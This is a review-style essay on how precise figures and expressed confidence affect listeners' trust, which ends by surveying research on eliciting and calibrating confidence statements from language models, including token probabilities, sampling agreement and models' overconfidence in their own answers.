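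Listeners also use a number's precision to guess why someone is telling them it. In a pilot study from *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), 45 people compared two reports of a marathon winner's time, "2 h 48 min" and "2 h 48 min 2.92 s". 82% picked the second as more likely to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind. A speaker would have little reason to mention fractions of a second if the winner had been minutes ahead.

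Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy found in 2008 that people's own estimates stay closer to a precise starting figure, such as 3.998, than to a round one, such as 4. They suggested a rival explanation that doesn't depend on the speaker, in which a precise figure calls up a finer mental scale, where the same number of steps covers less distance. Zhang and Schwarz tested the two explanations with basketball statistics. Participants read that LeBron James, ranked fifth in the league for shooting, had made either "50.2%" or "50%" of his shots. Guesses for the player ranked eighth averaged 47.3% after the precise figure and 41.0% after the round one. Precision made no reliable difference to guesses for the player ranked 108th. This fits the conversational account, since a decimal place is relevant only to a close rival, whereas a finer mental scale should have affected both guesses. Zhang and Schwarz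 allow that both processes may operate.

Alternatively, larger numbers may make quantities seem larger, so that 120 minutes feels longer than 2 hours. That could explain the battery estimates, but not the construction project, where the larger number led people to expect a shorter delay.

*Context, precision, and social perception* found in two experiments that the choice between exact and approximate wording also changed how people rated a speaker's status and solidarity. The experiments compared "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" and "fifty minutes".

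### When extra precision stops working

If listeners trust precise numbers because they assume the speaker is cooperative and informed, the effect should weaken when they doubt either. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) tested the speaker's knowledge with a news story about a new type of car, due in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the story came from the manufacturer's chief research officer, people who read "2 years" expected any delay to last 17.6 months, compared with 9.6 months for those who read "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, they expected 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference small enough to be chance.

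In another experiment, people read about a power company that promised to end a blackout within either "4 days" or "96 hours". When the company had a record of trustworthiness, those who read "4 days" put the chance that power would return at least a day early at 43%, while those who read "96 hours" put it at 17%. When the company had repeatedly falsified its financial reports, the unit made no reliable difference to their estimates.

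These experiments were fairly small, with 128 and 65 participants split across four groups. In the car experiment, precision affected the expected delay more for one source than for the other, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is good evidence that doubt about the speaker weakens the effect, but the evidence that it removes the effect completely is less good.

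Too many digits can also make a speaker seem less competent. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs in negotiations over property, jewellery, cars and jobs. More precise opening offers had more influence on amateurs. With experts, precision helped up to a point and then backfired, because they took an excessively precise offer as a sign of incompetence. Giving reasons for the figure prevented this. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *$384,961.42 for a House?*, car salespeople were willing to pay as much after a very precise bid that accounted for details such as recent inspections and a small scratch as they were after a moderately precise bid.

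Precise advice seems less likely to backfire than a precise price. In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze and Loschelder (2020) tested whether people would reject overly precise advice. Their 195 participants followed advice somewhat more as it became more precise, with no sign of a reversal. Participants who thought the advice was better also followed it more, but the researchers did not manipulate perceived quality, so they could not show that it was the cause. One possible reason for the difference between advice and prices is that people have to know a subject fairly well to notice that a figure is too exact. If so, extra digits will be most persuasive to people who know little about the subject.

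### Figures from a machine

On Grice's account, a number from a computer program should be different from one a person states, because no one chose its digits to communicate something. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) tested this by telling 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asking what the retailer had paid for it. Half learned the price from a major retailer. The others picked three shops from a list, and a program appeared to fetch the prices and display the average. The table shows how far below the retail price their estimates were.

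| Who supplied the price | After "$30" | After "$29.75" |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer | $8.20 below | $4.70 below |
| A computer program | $7.60 below | $8.10 below |

A more precise price kept people's estimates closer to it when it came from the retailer, but not when it came from the program. Each group had only about 28 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a dollar or two.

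Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) reached a different result in five studies of AI recommendations to consumers. People rated the recommendations more favourably, and were more willing to act on them, when the information was in a precise format. In three of the studies, a statistical analysis suggested that precision had this effect by increasing trust. The size of the effect depended on the accuracy of the AI system's information and the quality of the products it recommended.

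The two findings may be compatible, because the machines did different jobs. The average of three prices probably won't be a round number, so "$29.75" gave participants no reason to think well of the program. A system that recommends products makes something closer to a judgment, and consumers may take its digits as evidence of a careful calculation, even if they don't believe the system intends to communicate anything. The researchers also measured different things. Zhang and Schwarz recorded how far people moved from a figure when estimating something else, while Kim and colleagues recorded what people thought of the recommendation and whether they would follow it.

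A larger experiment on a health website found a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) had 3,422 American adults answer questions on a mock calculator, which then displayed an invented lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Each person saw a figure with zero to three decimal places, such as 2%, 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%. Of those who saw a whole number, 52% rated it highly believable, compared with 42% to 45% of those who saw decimals. The average ratings on the six-point scale were close, at 4.35 for whole numbers and 4.19 for three decimals.

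Participants then got a second estimate with a different number of decimals and compared the two. Most saw no difference. Among the rest, more people thought the longer number was more scientific (20%, against 11% for the shorter one), yet slightly more believed the shorter one (11% against 9%). So a number can look more scientific without being more convincing. Witteman and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to understand. People may also doubt that anyone can know a person's cancer risk to a thousandth of a percentage point, in which case they were reacting much as Loschelder's experts did.

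It would be reasonable for readers to doubt a very precise number. Witteman and colleagues describe how a 55-year-old woman could consult two real websites about her risk of breast cancer over the next ten years and get 2.1% from one and 5.05399% from the other. The second figure has five decimal places, although the two estimates differ by about three percentage points.

Chatbots fall between a price-averaging program and a human adviser, because they compute their answers but present them in conversational sentences. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, showed 227 people a chatbot's advice on account security or mask wearing, in either a "precise" or a supportive style. The precise style had only limited effects on people's trust in the chatbot's competence. But "precise" here meant structured wording, such as a numbered list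 of steps, so the result is little evidence about how people respond to exact figures. If readers apply Grice's assumption to a chatbot, they will suppose that it gives only the digits it has grounds for, which is risky because a language model can generate "2,611" as easily as "about 2,600".

### Whether exact answers are more accurate

In the experiments on units and decimals, the researchers decided who saw which version. The extra digits therefore carried no information about accuracy, and any extra trust was unwarranted. In ordinary life, putting more trust in precise numbers could be sensible if people tend to give more digits when they know more.

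Welsh and colleagues tested whether precise numbers earn more trust than they deserve. Forty people in Adelaide read forty facts with four-digit answers, took a short break, and then answered questions on twenty of the facts, rating their confidence in each answer. None of the true answers ended in zero, so participants who gave an answer ending in zero had probably rounded it. The researchers measured precision by counting the zeros at the end of each answer, and accuracy by the percentage error.

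People gave about half of their answers to the last digit, and those answers tended to be more accurate. Within each person's answers, the correlation between precision and accuracy averaged .22. As a rough guide, this means the more precise of two answers from the same person will be the more accurate one about 57% of the time. Stated confidence predicted accuracy only slightly better, with an average correlation of .27. Among people who sometimes rounded, precision still had a correlation of .18 with accuracy after the researchers accounted for stated confidence, so it added information that the confidence ratings lacked.

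Welsh and colleagues consider this a hard test because people had seen only unrounded figures and so had less reason to round. But the design may also have strengthened the result, since anyone who remembered a fact perfectly would give a fully precise answer. In a pilot study with no learning phase, where 36 students found the questions very difficult, the correlation was .51.

Seven of the forty people never rounded. Their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for the others, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think these seven filled in the last digits more or less at random when they didn't know them. The group is very small, but the result matters for someone choosing between advisers, as players did in the pricing game. A listener who knows a speaker's habits can learn a little from whether she rounds on a particular occasion, but someone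 comparing two strangers by their digits may be picking the one who never rounds.

People also round the ends of their ranges, and listeners can take those too literally. Someone who says "100 to 500" may mean roughly 100 to roughly 500. Welsh and colleagues reanalysed ranges that 123 petroleum professionals had given with 80% confidence, only 42% of which had contained the true value. When they widened each range at each end by half the unit to which the speaker had rounded, so that 100 to 500 became 50 to 550, the share rose to 51%, though most of the shortfall from 80% remained. Widening any set of ranges will raise the hit rate, but the size of the increase suggests that part of people's apparent overprecision comes from reading round numbers as exact ones.

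Welsh and colleagues left open whether listeners interpret precision correctly. To find out, researchers would need to show listeners real answers of known accuracy, then compare how much more they trust the more precise answers with how much more accurate those answers are.

### What an honest range costs

A speaker can avoid false precision by giving a range, but listeners don't always prefer a range wide enough to be right. In an experiment that Yaniv and Foster published in 1995, people compared two estimates of a quantity whose true value was $22.5 billion. According to Zhang and Schwarz, 80% preferred "$18–$20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", though only the second range contains the true value.

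People may still trust a published figure that comes with a range. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, either alone or with a numerical range or verbal caveat. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the caveat was verbal. A numerical range therefore seems to let a source be honest about uncertainty without losing much trust, at least for figures of this kind.

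On cancer risk, Witteman and colleagues cite interviews in which people found ranges more credible than single figures, and a later experiment that found no overall difference in credibility. But people in that experiment who read the range in text thought their risk was larger.

A range can protect a speaker's credibility when nobody could know the exact figure. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten's "congruence principle", which holds that an estimate should be only as precise as the subject allows. A speaker who gives a single number for something that can't be calculated will seem less credible, while "a 60–80% chance" still gives a number without claiming too much precision.

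Rounding is another remedy for false precision, but critics object that it throws information away. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a forecaster who thinks there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Saying "10%" sounds more modest, but the listener can't tell whether the forecaster rounded or meant 10%. The post recommends keeping the 12% and separately stating how firm it is.

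Rounding can, however, leave news readers with more accurate information. In a preregistered experiment, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022, *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*) gave people news stories with either precise or rounded figures, then asked them to recall the numbers and make estimates from them. Those who had read the rounded figures came closer to the precise values, which they had never seen. Whole numbers were also easier to remember in the risk calculator experiment, where 93% of people could recall a whole-number risk exactly about ten minutes later, compared with 43% for a risk with three decimals. Even when Witteman and colleagues accepted any answer within half of the original figure, people did slightly better with whole numbers.

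*Psychological AI* gives an example from what appears to be the same news experiment. One version of a story reported that the University of California had made offers to 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, and the other reported 30,000 of 40,000. The true share is about 70%, and the rounded figures give 75%. Readers of the rounded version still estimated the percentage more accurately, presumably because they could do the division in their heads.

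## Whether confident speakers earn more trust than they deserve

When listeners have no other information, they tend to trust the speaker who sounds surest. If they can see immediately who was right, they mostly judge by that instead, and a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong loses more credibility than a hesitant one. But listeners often can't see who was right, and a speaker's confidence makes them less inclined to check.

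### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. It can be a sensible rule. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant when only one has heard anything about the options. The better-informed friend will probably speak more firmly, so the other does well to go along, even without hearing the reasons. Thomas and McFadyen, who introduced the idea in 1995, showed mathematically that the rule leads to the best joint choice when both people want the same outcome and each expresses confidence in proportion to what they know. A used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years doesn't want the same outcome as his customers, so they have little reason to be swayed by his confidence.

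The best-known evidence that confidence can mislead people comes from Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other favored the same direction on every stock but was 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80%, for example, when the first said 65%. Both were therefore right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks. Two-thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The students also thought that this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions.

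The students had seen how the stocks did, so they had evidence to go on. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suggest one reason they might still have gone wrong. Suppose, to simplify, that one adviser says 75% about every stock and the other says 90%, and both are right about the same 18 stocks out of 24. The surer adviser's figure is closer to what happened on those 18 stocks and further away on the other six. Someone who compares the advisers one stock at a time will think the surer one is usually better, despite that adviser's worse Brier score (0.21 against 0.19).

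### When listeners can see the results

People trust a confident speaker less after an obvious mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this with court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. The British Psychological Society describes one of their experiments, in which 103 people considered a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

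The researchers propose that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they learn otherwise. When a confident witness makes a mistake, listeners learn that her confidence means little, whereas a hesitant witness had warned them that she might be wrong. In a follow-up by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), people chose between two opposing witnesses, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom they believed. The tendency to judge speakers by their calibration seems to develop with age. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six took account of how confident and how accurate a speaker was, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

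Sah and colleagues wanted to know why Tenney's participants punished overconfidence while Price and Stone's rewarded it. They had 184 people, mostly students, estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with a chance of a cash prize that rose with accuracy. A fictional adviser then named a ten-pound band and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. The adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five, and participants learned the true weight each time. At the end they rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale:

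| Adviser's average confidence | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| 30% | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the rating by about a third of a point when the adviser was right and lowered it by about 0.6 of a point when the adviser was wrong. An adviser who cared only about these ratings should therefore have sounded confident only when more than about two-thirds likely to be right. The researchers also measured how far people moved their own estimates towards the advice, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Accuracy had a large effect on this measure, but confidence had no reliable effect.

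In a second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, some participants automatically learned whether the adviser had been right. Others could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they were playing for, and the rest never found out. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
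| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance, but those in the other two rows are unlikely to be. So even a small price for checking was enough to restore the confidence heuristic. Confidence also discouraged people from buying feedback. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People who never bought any rated their advisers' credibility fairly low, yet they followed a confident adviser about twice as much as a hesitant one (0.83 against 0.42). They seem to have been more cautious in rating their advisers than in acting on the advice.

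Sah and colleagues think Price and Stone's students may have focused less on accuracy because they made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake. The gap between the advisers was also much smaller, at 15 points rather than 65.

The penalty therefore applies only if listeners can easily see both how sure the speaker was and how the claim turned out. This is much easier with weather forecasts and sports tips than with the predictions of political candidates and management consultants, which are often vague, conditional or years away from being settled.

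The listener also has to see enough claims to detect overconfidence. The overconfident adviser in these experiments was very easy to catch, because someone who was right on 95% of the claims they made with 95% confidence would get five in a row wrong only about once in three million tries. Ordinary overconfidence is harder to spot. An adviser who always says "90%" but is right 75% of the time will make at most one mistake in 63% of runs of five claims. A perfectly calibrated adviser who says "90%" would make exactly one mistake in about a third of such runs.

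Speakers may also escape the penalty by expressing confidence nonverbally. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2018) compares verbal and nonverbal expressions of confidence. Meikle says in Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018) that candidates who expressed too much confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after people learned that it was excessive. Perhaps this is because a firm voice or an upright posture isn't a definite claim that people can later prove wrong.

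### Whether the speaker had good evidence

A speaker who turns out to be wrong may still have had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, imagine a witness who confidently identifies a man as the passenger in a car, unaware that it was really his identical twin. A second witness confidently names the right man, but only by luck, since camera footage shows that she could not have seen his face.

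In two experiments, people restored their trust in a confident speaker who had been wrong but had strong evidence, and trusted a confident speaker less if the speaker had been right on weak evidence. This is sensible, because a lucky guess is little evidence that the speaker's next claim will be right. It also fits earlier experiments by Markus Kneer (2018), in which people thought it acceptable to assert something false with good grounds for believing it, but unacceptable to assert something on poor grounds.

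Judging people by their evidence is also practical because a listener can ask "How do you know?" long before the outcome is clear. But the lottery-ticket experiment suggests that people are least likely to ask when the speaker sounds sure.

### Uncertain advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser who worries about being proved wrong might prefer to admit some doubt. How listeners react depends on what the doubt is about. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think the stock will rise" is expressing doubt about their own judgment, while one who says "there's a 70% chance that the stock will rise" is describing an uncertain future and can sound completely confident.

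In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons studied responses to confident advisers separately from responses to definite advice, in 11 experiments with 4,806 people on predictions about stocks, sports and the weather. LSJ's *confident advisers valued over certain ones* reports that people generally preferred advisers who sounded confident. But they rated uncertain advice, such as a range or a probability, at least as highly as a definite prediction, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. When choosing directly between two advisers, most were inclined to pick the one whose advice included the uncertainty. The exception was "probably", which people disliked from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

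Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, though not every difference was statistically significant. This is compatible with Yaniv and Foster's finding that most people preferred a narrow range that missed the truth to a wide one that contained it. In that comparison both estimates were ranges and the narrow one was much more informative, whereas an interval around a forecast adds information to it.

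Whether an adviser should use numbers or words for a probability is less clear. Jenkins, Harris and Lark found in 2017 and 2018 that when something improbable happened, people thought better of a forecaster who had called it a 20% chance than of one who had called it "unlikely". Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, suspected that this finding was incomplete. They asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock, acting on the forecast, and then learning whether the stock rose or fell.

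When the adviser had given the stock a low chance of rising and it rose, "about a 20% chance" hurt credibility less than "unlikely", as in the earlier studies. When the stock fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" got more credit. For high probabilities, "likely" and "about a 70% chance" did equally well. The researchers' explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the stock not rising, so it sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility that the stock will rise, so the recommendation is less clear and the adviser gets less credit or blame for the outcome.

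Participants in this experiment also judged the adviser on a single outcome, which is very weak evidence of whether 20% was a good estimate. The outcome still had by far the largest effect on credibility, so a well-calibrated adviser will sometimes lose trust for no good reason.

Some listeners distrust very high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself seemed highly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, so some could seem more expert by being less confident on average but more variable. This is somewhat reasonable, but the variation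 helps a listener only if the adviser is more confident in the predictions that turn out to be right.

### Why "I am certain" can weaken a claim

People often trust a statement less when the speaker calls it certain, even though "certain" is at the top of most scales of probability words. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports this effect in nine studies with 2,784 people. In the first, Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says "I am certain" that another town is 50 miles away. When asked who seemed more confident, 58% chose Alfred. If "certain" simply meant 100%, most people should have chosen Bruno. The majority was small, though, and the effect depends on who is speaking and about what.

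The likely reason is that listeners believe plain statements by default. People rarely say "I am certain it is raining" unless someone has questioned it, so "certain" suggests that the matter is in dispute. It also suggests that the speaker has made a judgment, whereas a plain statement could report a measurement or an established fact. This may be why people found "it is certain" more credible than "I am certain", which draws attention to the speaker. Similarly, people thought experts agreed more on climate predictions that did not mention certainty.

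Calling a number "certain" can also make it less exact. If it is certain that Henry made four errors, he didn't make fewer, but he may have made five. In a problem about a rescue, most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, whereas "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. People may therefore trust "certain" estimates less partly because they read them as minimums.

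A plain sentence that gives an exact figure can be the strongest signal of confidence, whether or not the figure is right. Listeners trust it by default, and the extra digits suggest knowledge. It also states no probability that a listener could later compare with the speaker's record.

### When confidence deserves trust

Extra trust in a confident speaker is reasonable if that speaker is more likely to be right. Confident speakers do seem more likely to be right when people share a goal and have no reason to bluff. Pulford and colleagues tested such a case with 56 students working in pairs. Each pair tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs, using facial likenesses of the kind police make from witnesses' descriptions. One partner had a good likeness and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's. Both earned the most if they agreed on the right face, and neither earned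 anything if they disagreed.

In a pilot study, people working alone with the poor likenesses had chosen the right face 7% of the time. Students with the same likenesses chose it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Students with the good likenesses did slightly worse after talking, at 66% compared with 73% for people working alone, so their partners sometimes talked them out of the right answer.

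A second experiment, in which pairs compared the sizes of shapes, shows that confidence can be a useful guide even when people are badly calibrated. Working alone, people with weak evidence were about 74% sure on average but right only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so anyone who took their confidence literally would have trusted them far too much. People with strong evidence were about 86% sure and right about 90% of the time. But in pairs, the partner with the stronger evidence persuaded the other on 86% of trials, because the listener only had to recognise who was surer. A third experiment found similar effects when partners communicated by instant messaging, so people don't need to hear or see each other to pick up on confidence.

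Confidence is also informative when one person makes several claims. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a study by Stephenson in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy within each person's answers averaged .48. In the experiment by Welsh and colleagues on remembering figures, it was .27. A listener can therefore use a speaker's confidence to help decide which of that speaker's claims to believe, but these correlations don't show that a more confident speaker is more accurate than a less confident one.

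In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether headlines were accurate. People who were confident in a specific judgment were more likely to be right, but those who were more confident in their abilities in general were less accurate.

Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that when police conduct a line-up properly, an eyewitness who is highly confident at the first identification is usually right, while one with low confidence is much more likely to be wrong. By the trial, however, repeated identifications and coaching may have inflated the witness's confidence, as Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications* explains. A jury that hears only the later statement may therefore trust it far more than it deserves.

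Confidence can be a poor guide to the quality of professional advice, because clients often can't check the advice and advisers may gain from sounding sure. Van Zant (2021) found that advisers overstate their confidence to promote themselves. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or wishful*, compared lawyers' predictions about their own cases with the outcomes and found that the lawyers were overconfident overall. Lawyers with more years of experience were no better calibrated, although they had had more chances to learn from their results. Asking lawyers to think of reasons why they might fall short of their goals made no difference either. A client choosing between two lawyers would learn more from their past predictions and results than from how sure each one sounds.

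## How to get a confidence statement from a language model

There are five common ways to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer. A user can ask it for a percentage, or for a phrase such as "very likely". A developer can read the token probability of the answer, or ask the model whether the answer is true and read the probability of "true". Anyone can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods measure different things, and their results also depend on details of the procedure, such as who appears to have given the answer.

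### Five methods

The table applies each method to one question: "What is the longest river in the United States?" The outputs are only illustrations.

| Method | Sample prompt | Sample output | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The question, then "Answer briefly and give the chance, from 0% to 100%, that you are right." | "Missouri, 85%" | A few extra words | Chat window |
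| Words | The question, then "Rate your answer: almost certain, likely, even odds, unlikely or almost impossible." | "Missouri, likely" | A few extra words | Chat window |
| Token probability | The question, then "Reply with the name only." | "Missouri", with a probability of 0.72 | Nothing extra | Token probabilities |
| True or false | The question, then "Proposed answer: Missouri. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" | "(A)", with a probability of 0.81 | A second short request | Token probabilities |
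| Agreement | The question alone, in ten separate conversations | "Missouri" seven times and "Mississippi" three times, so 0.7 | Ten requests instead of one | Chat window, or programming access to automate it |

Taken literally, a percentage is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, but it may not reflect the model's token probabilities or its past accuracy.

Confidence expressed in words has the same weakness, and someone also has to decide what probability each phrase stands for. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023) tried two ways of turning phrases into probabilities. One used a survey of 123 people, and the other used how often the model had been right when it chose each phrase. On questions about common misconceptions, the second method cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 0.24 to 0.08. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) also reports that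 a phrase corresponds to quite a different probability when a model uses it than when a person does, and proposes a similar correction.

A correction that works for one kind of question may fail for another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the hedging phrases of 13 models with how consistently each model gave the same answer. They used part of a test to estimate the confidence each phrase expressed, then used those estimates to predict consistency on the rest of the test. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied the estimates to a different test, the error was 0.12 to 0.29.

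A token probability estimates how likely the model is to produce a particular wording after a particular prompt. When an answer has several tokens, developers often take the geometric mean of their probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method works best when the model chooses from lettered options, because the probability then can't be split between different wordings of the same answer.

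Post-training tends to push token probabilities towards 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this in one assistant by "adjusting the temperature", which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With their setting of T = 2.5, a 95% probability on one of two options becomes 76%.

The true-or-false method estimates the probability that a proposed answer is correct, however the answer is worded. A chat window shows only "true" or "false", not the probability, so the user loses most of the information. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers without worked examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Giving the models twenty worked examples improved the calibration. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such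 as computer code.

Agreement estimates how consistently the model gives an answer. Liu and Cohan use a version that also works for longer replies:

confidence = 1 − (samples that contradict the answer / all samples)

A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and calculates how spread out they are across the groups. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model answers "Missouri" 70% of the time, the share of "Missouri" answers in ten samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

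Researchers with full access to a model can also read its internal activity, which *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as a separate family of methods.

### How the methods developed

The early work used models without post-training. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model predicted this well for new trivia questions (an AUROC of 0.86) but much worse for a story-completion task (0.61).

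In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. In their example, the model answers 952 − 55 with 897 and gives its confidence as "61%" or "Medium".

Tian and colleagues found that post-trained assistants could do this without special training. When they asked GPT-3.5 trivia questions, its stated percentages had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.14 for agreement among ten samples. Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, often helped further. On science questions, GPT-3.5's ECE fell from 0.23 with one guess to 0.07 with four. But its percentages distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly any better, so the extra guesses seem mainly to have lowered percentages that were too high.

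Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found instead that agreement among samples worked better than stated confidence. Stated confidence tended to be too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express confidence.

Tian and colleagues had found that asking for a step-by-step explanation did not improve stated confidence, but later work supports long reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied DeepSeek R1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It was overconfident when it answered and then rated itself, but much less so when they forced it to reason for a long time first. They suggest that long reasoning lets a model explore several possible answers, much as repeated sampling does. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), telling models that they are good at judging their own knowledge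 also brings the confidence they express closer to their internal confidence.

### The text before the answer

Studies may disagree partly because researchers read token probabilities in different ways. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on four sets of questions with five open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong the same, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability.

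The answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had asked for a short guess and a probability. This is probably because a chatbot often starts its reply with a full sentence, so a bare "Missouri" is improbable even if the model would have named the right river. Asking for a short guess accounted for most of the change in how well token probability separated right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the prompt also asked for a probability.

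This was enough to change which method looked better:

| Measure of confidence | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability, read after the question alone | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
| Token probability, read after the original prompt | 0.76 |

When the researchers used the question alone, the AUROCs of stated confidence and token probability differed by an average of 0.145 across the 20 combinations of model and question set. Switching to the original prompt changed that difference by 0.189. For ECE, the average difference was 0.304 and the change was 0.287. A comparison of the two methods therefore means little unless the researchers report the full prompt. Most of the models were small, but the change also appeared in four larger ones.

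Stated confidence also depends on wording. When Kim and Kang asked models to rate trivia answers, the models gave the reference spelling of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form of it. They gave a correct answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

### Whose answer it is

Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, call this "ownership bias". They gave six open models multiple-choice questions, placed each of the four options in turn in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message, and asked how confident the model was in that option.

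| Method | Extra confidence in "own" answer | ECE, "own" answer | ECE, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 16 points | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Words | 27 points | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The researchers' headline figure of "up to 26%" is in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The direction of the effect is surprising because chatbots have a reputation for agreeing with their users. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to be confident in it.

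They recommend presenting the model's answer as if it came from the user before asking for a confidence rating. This made a large difference, but the multiple-choice test probably exaggerates the benefit. Three of the four options were always wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced the error. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and still to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

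The same bias appeared, usually to a smaller degree, in mathematics problems and other questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed it, giving its "own" answers 8 to 22 points more confidence, depending on the method. The researchers wrote the answers into the conversation in all these tests, so the bias may be larger or smaller when a model has produced the answer itself.

### Stated confidence and internal signals

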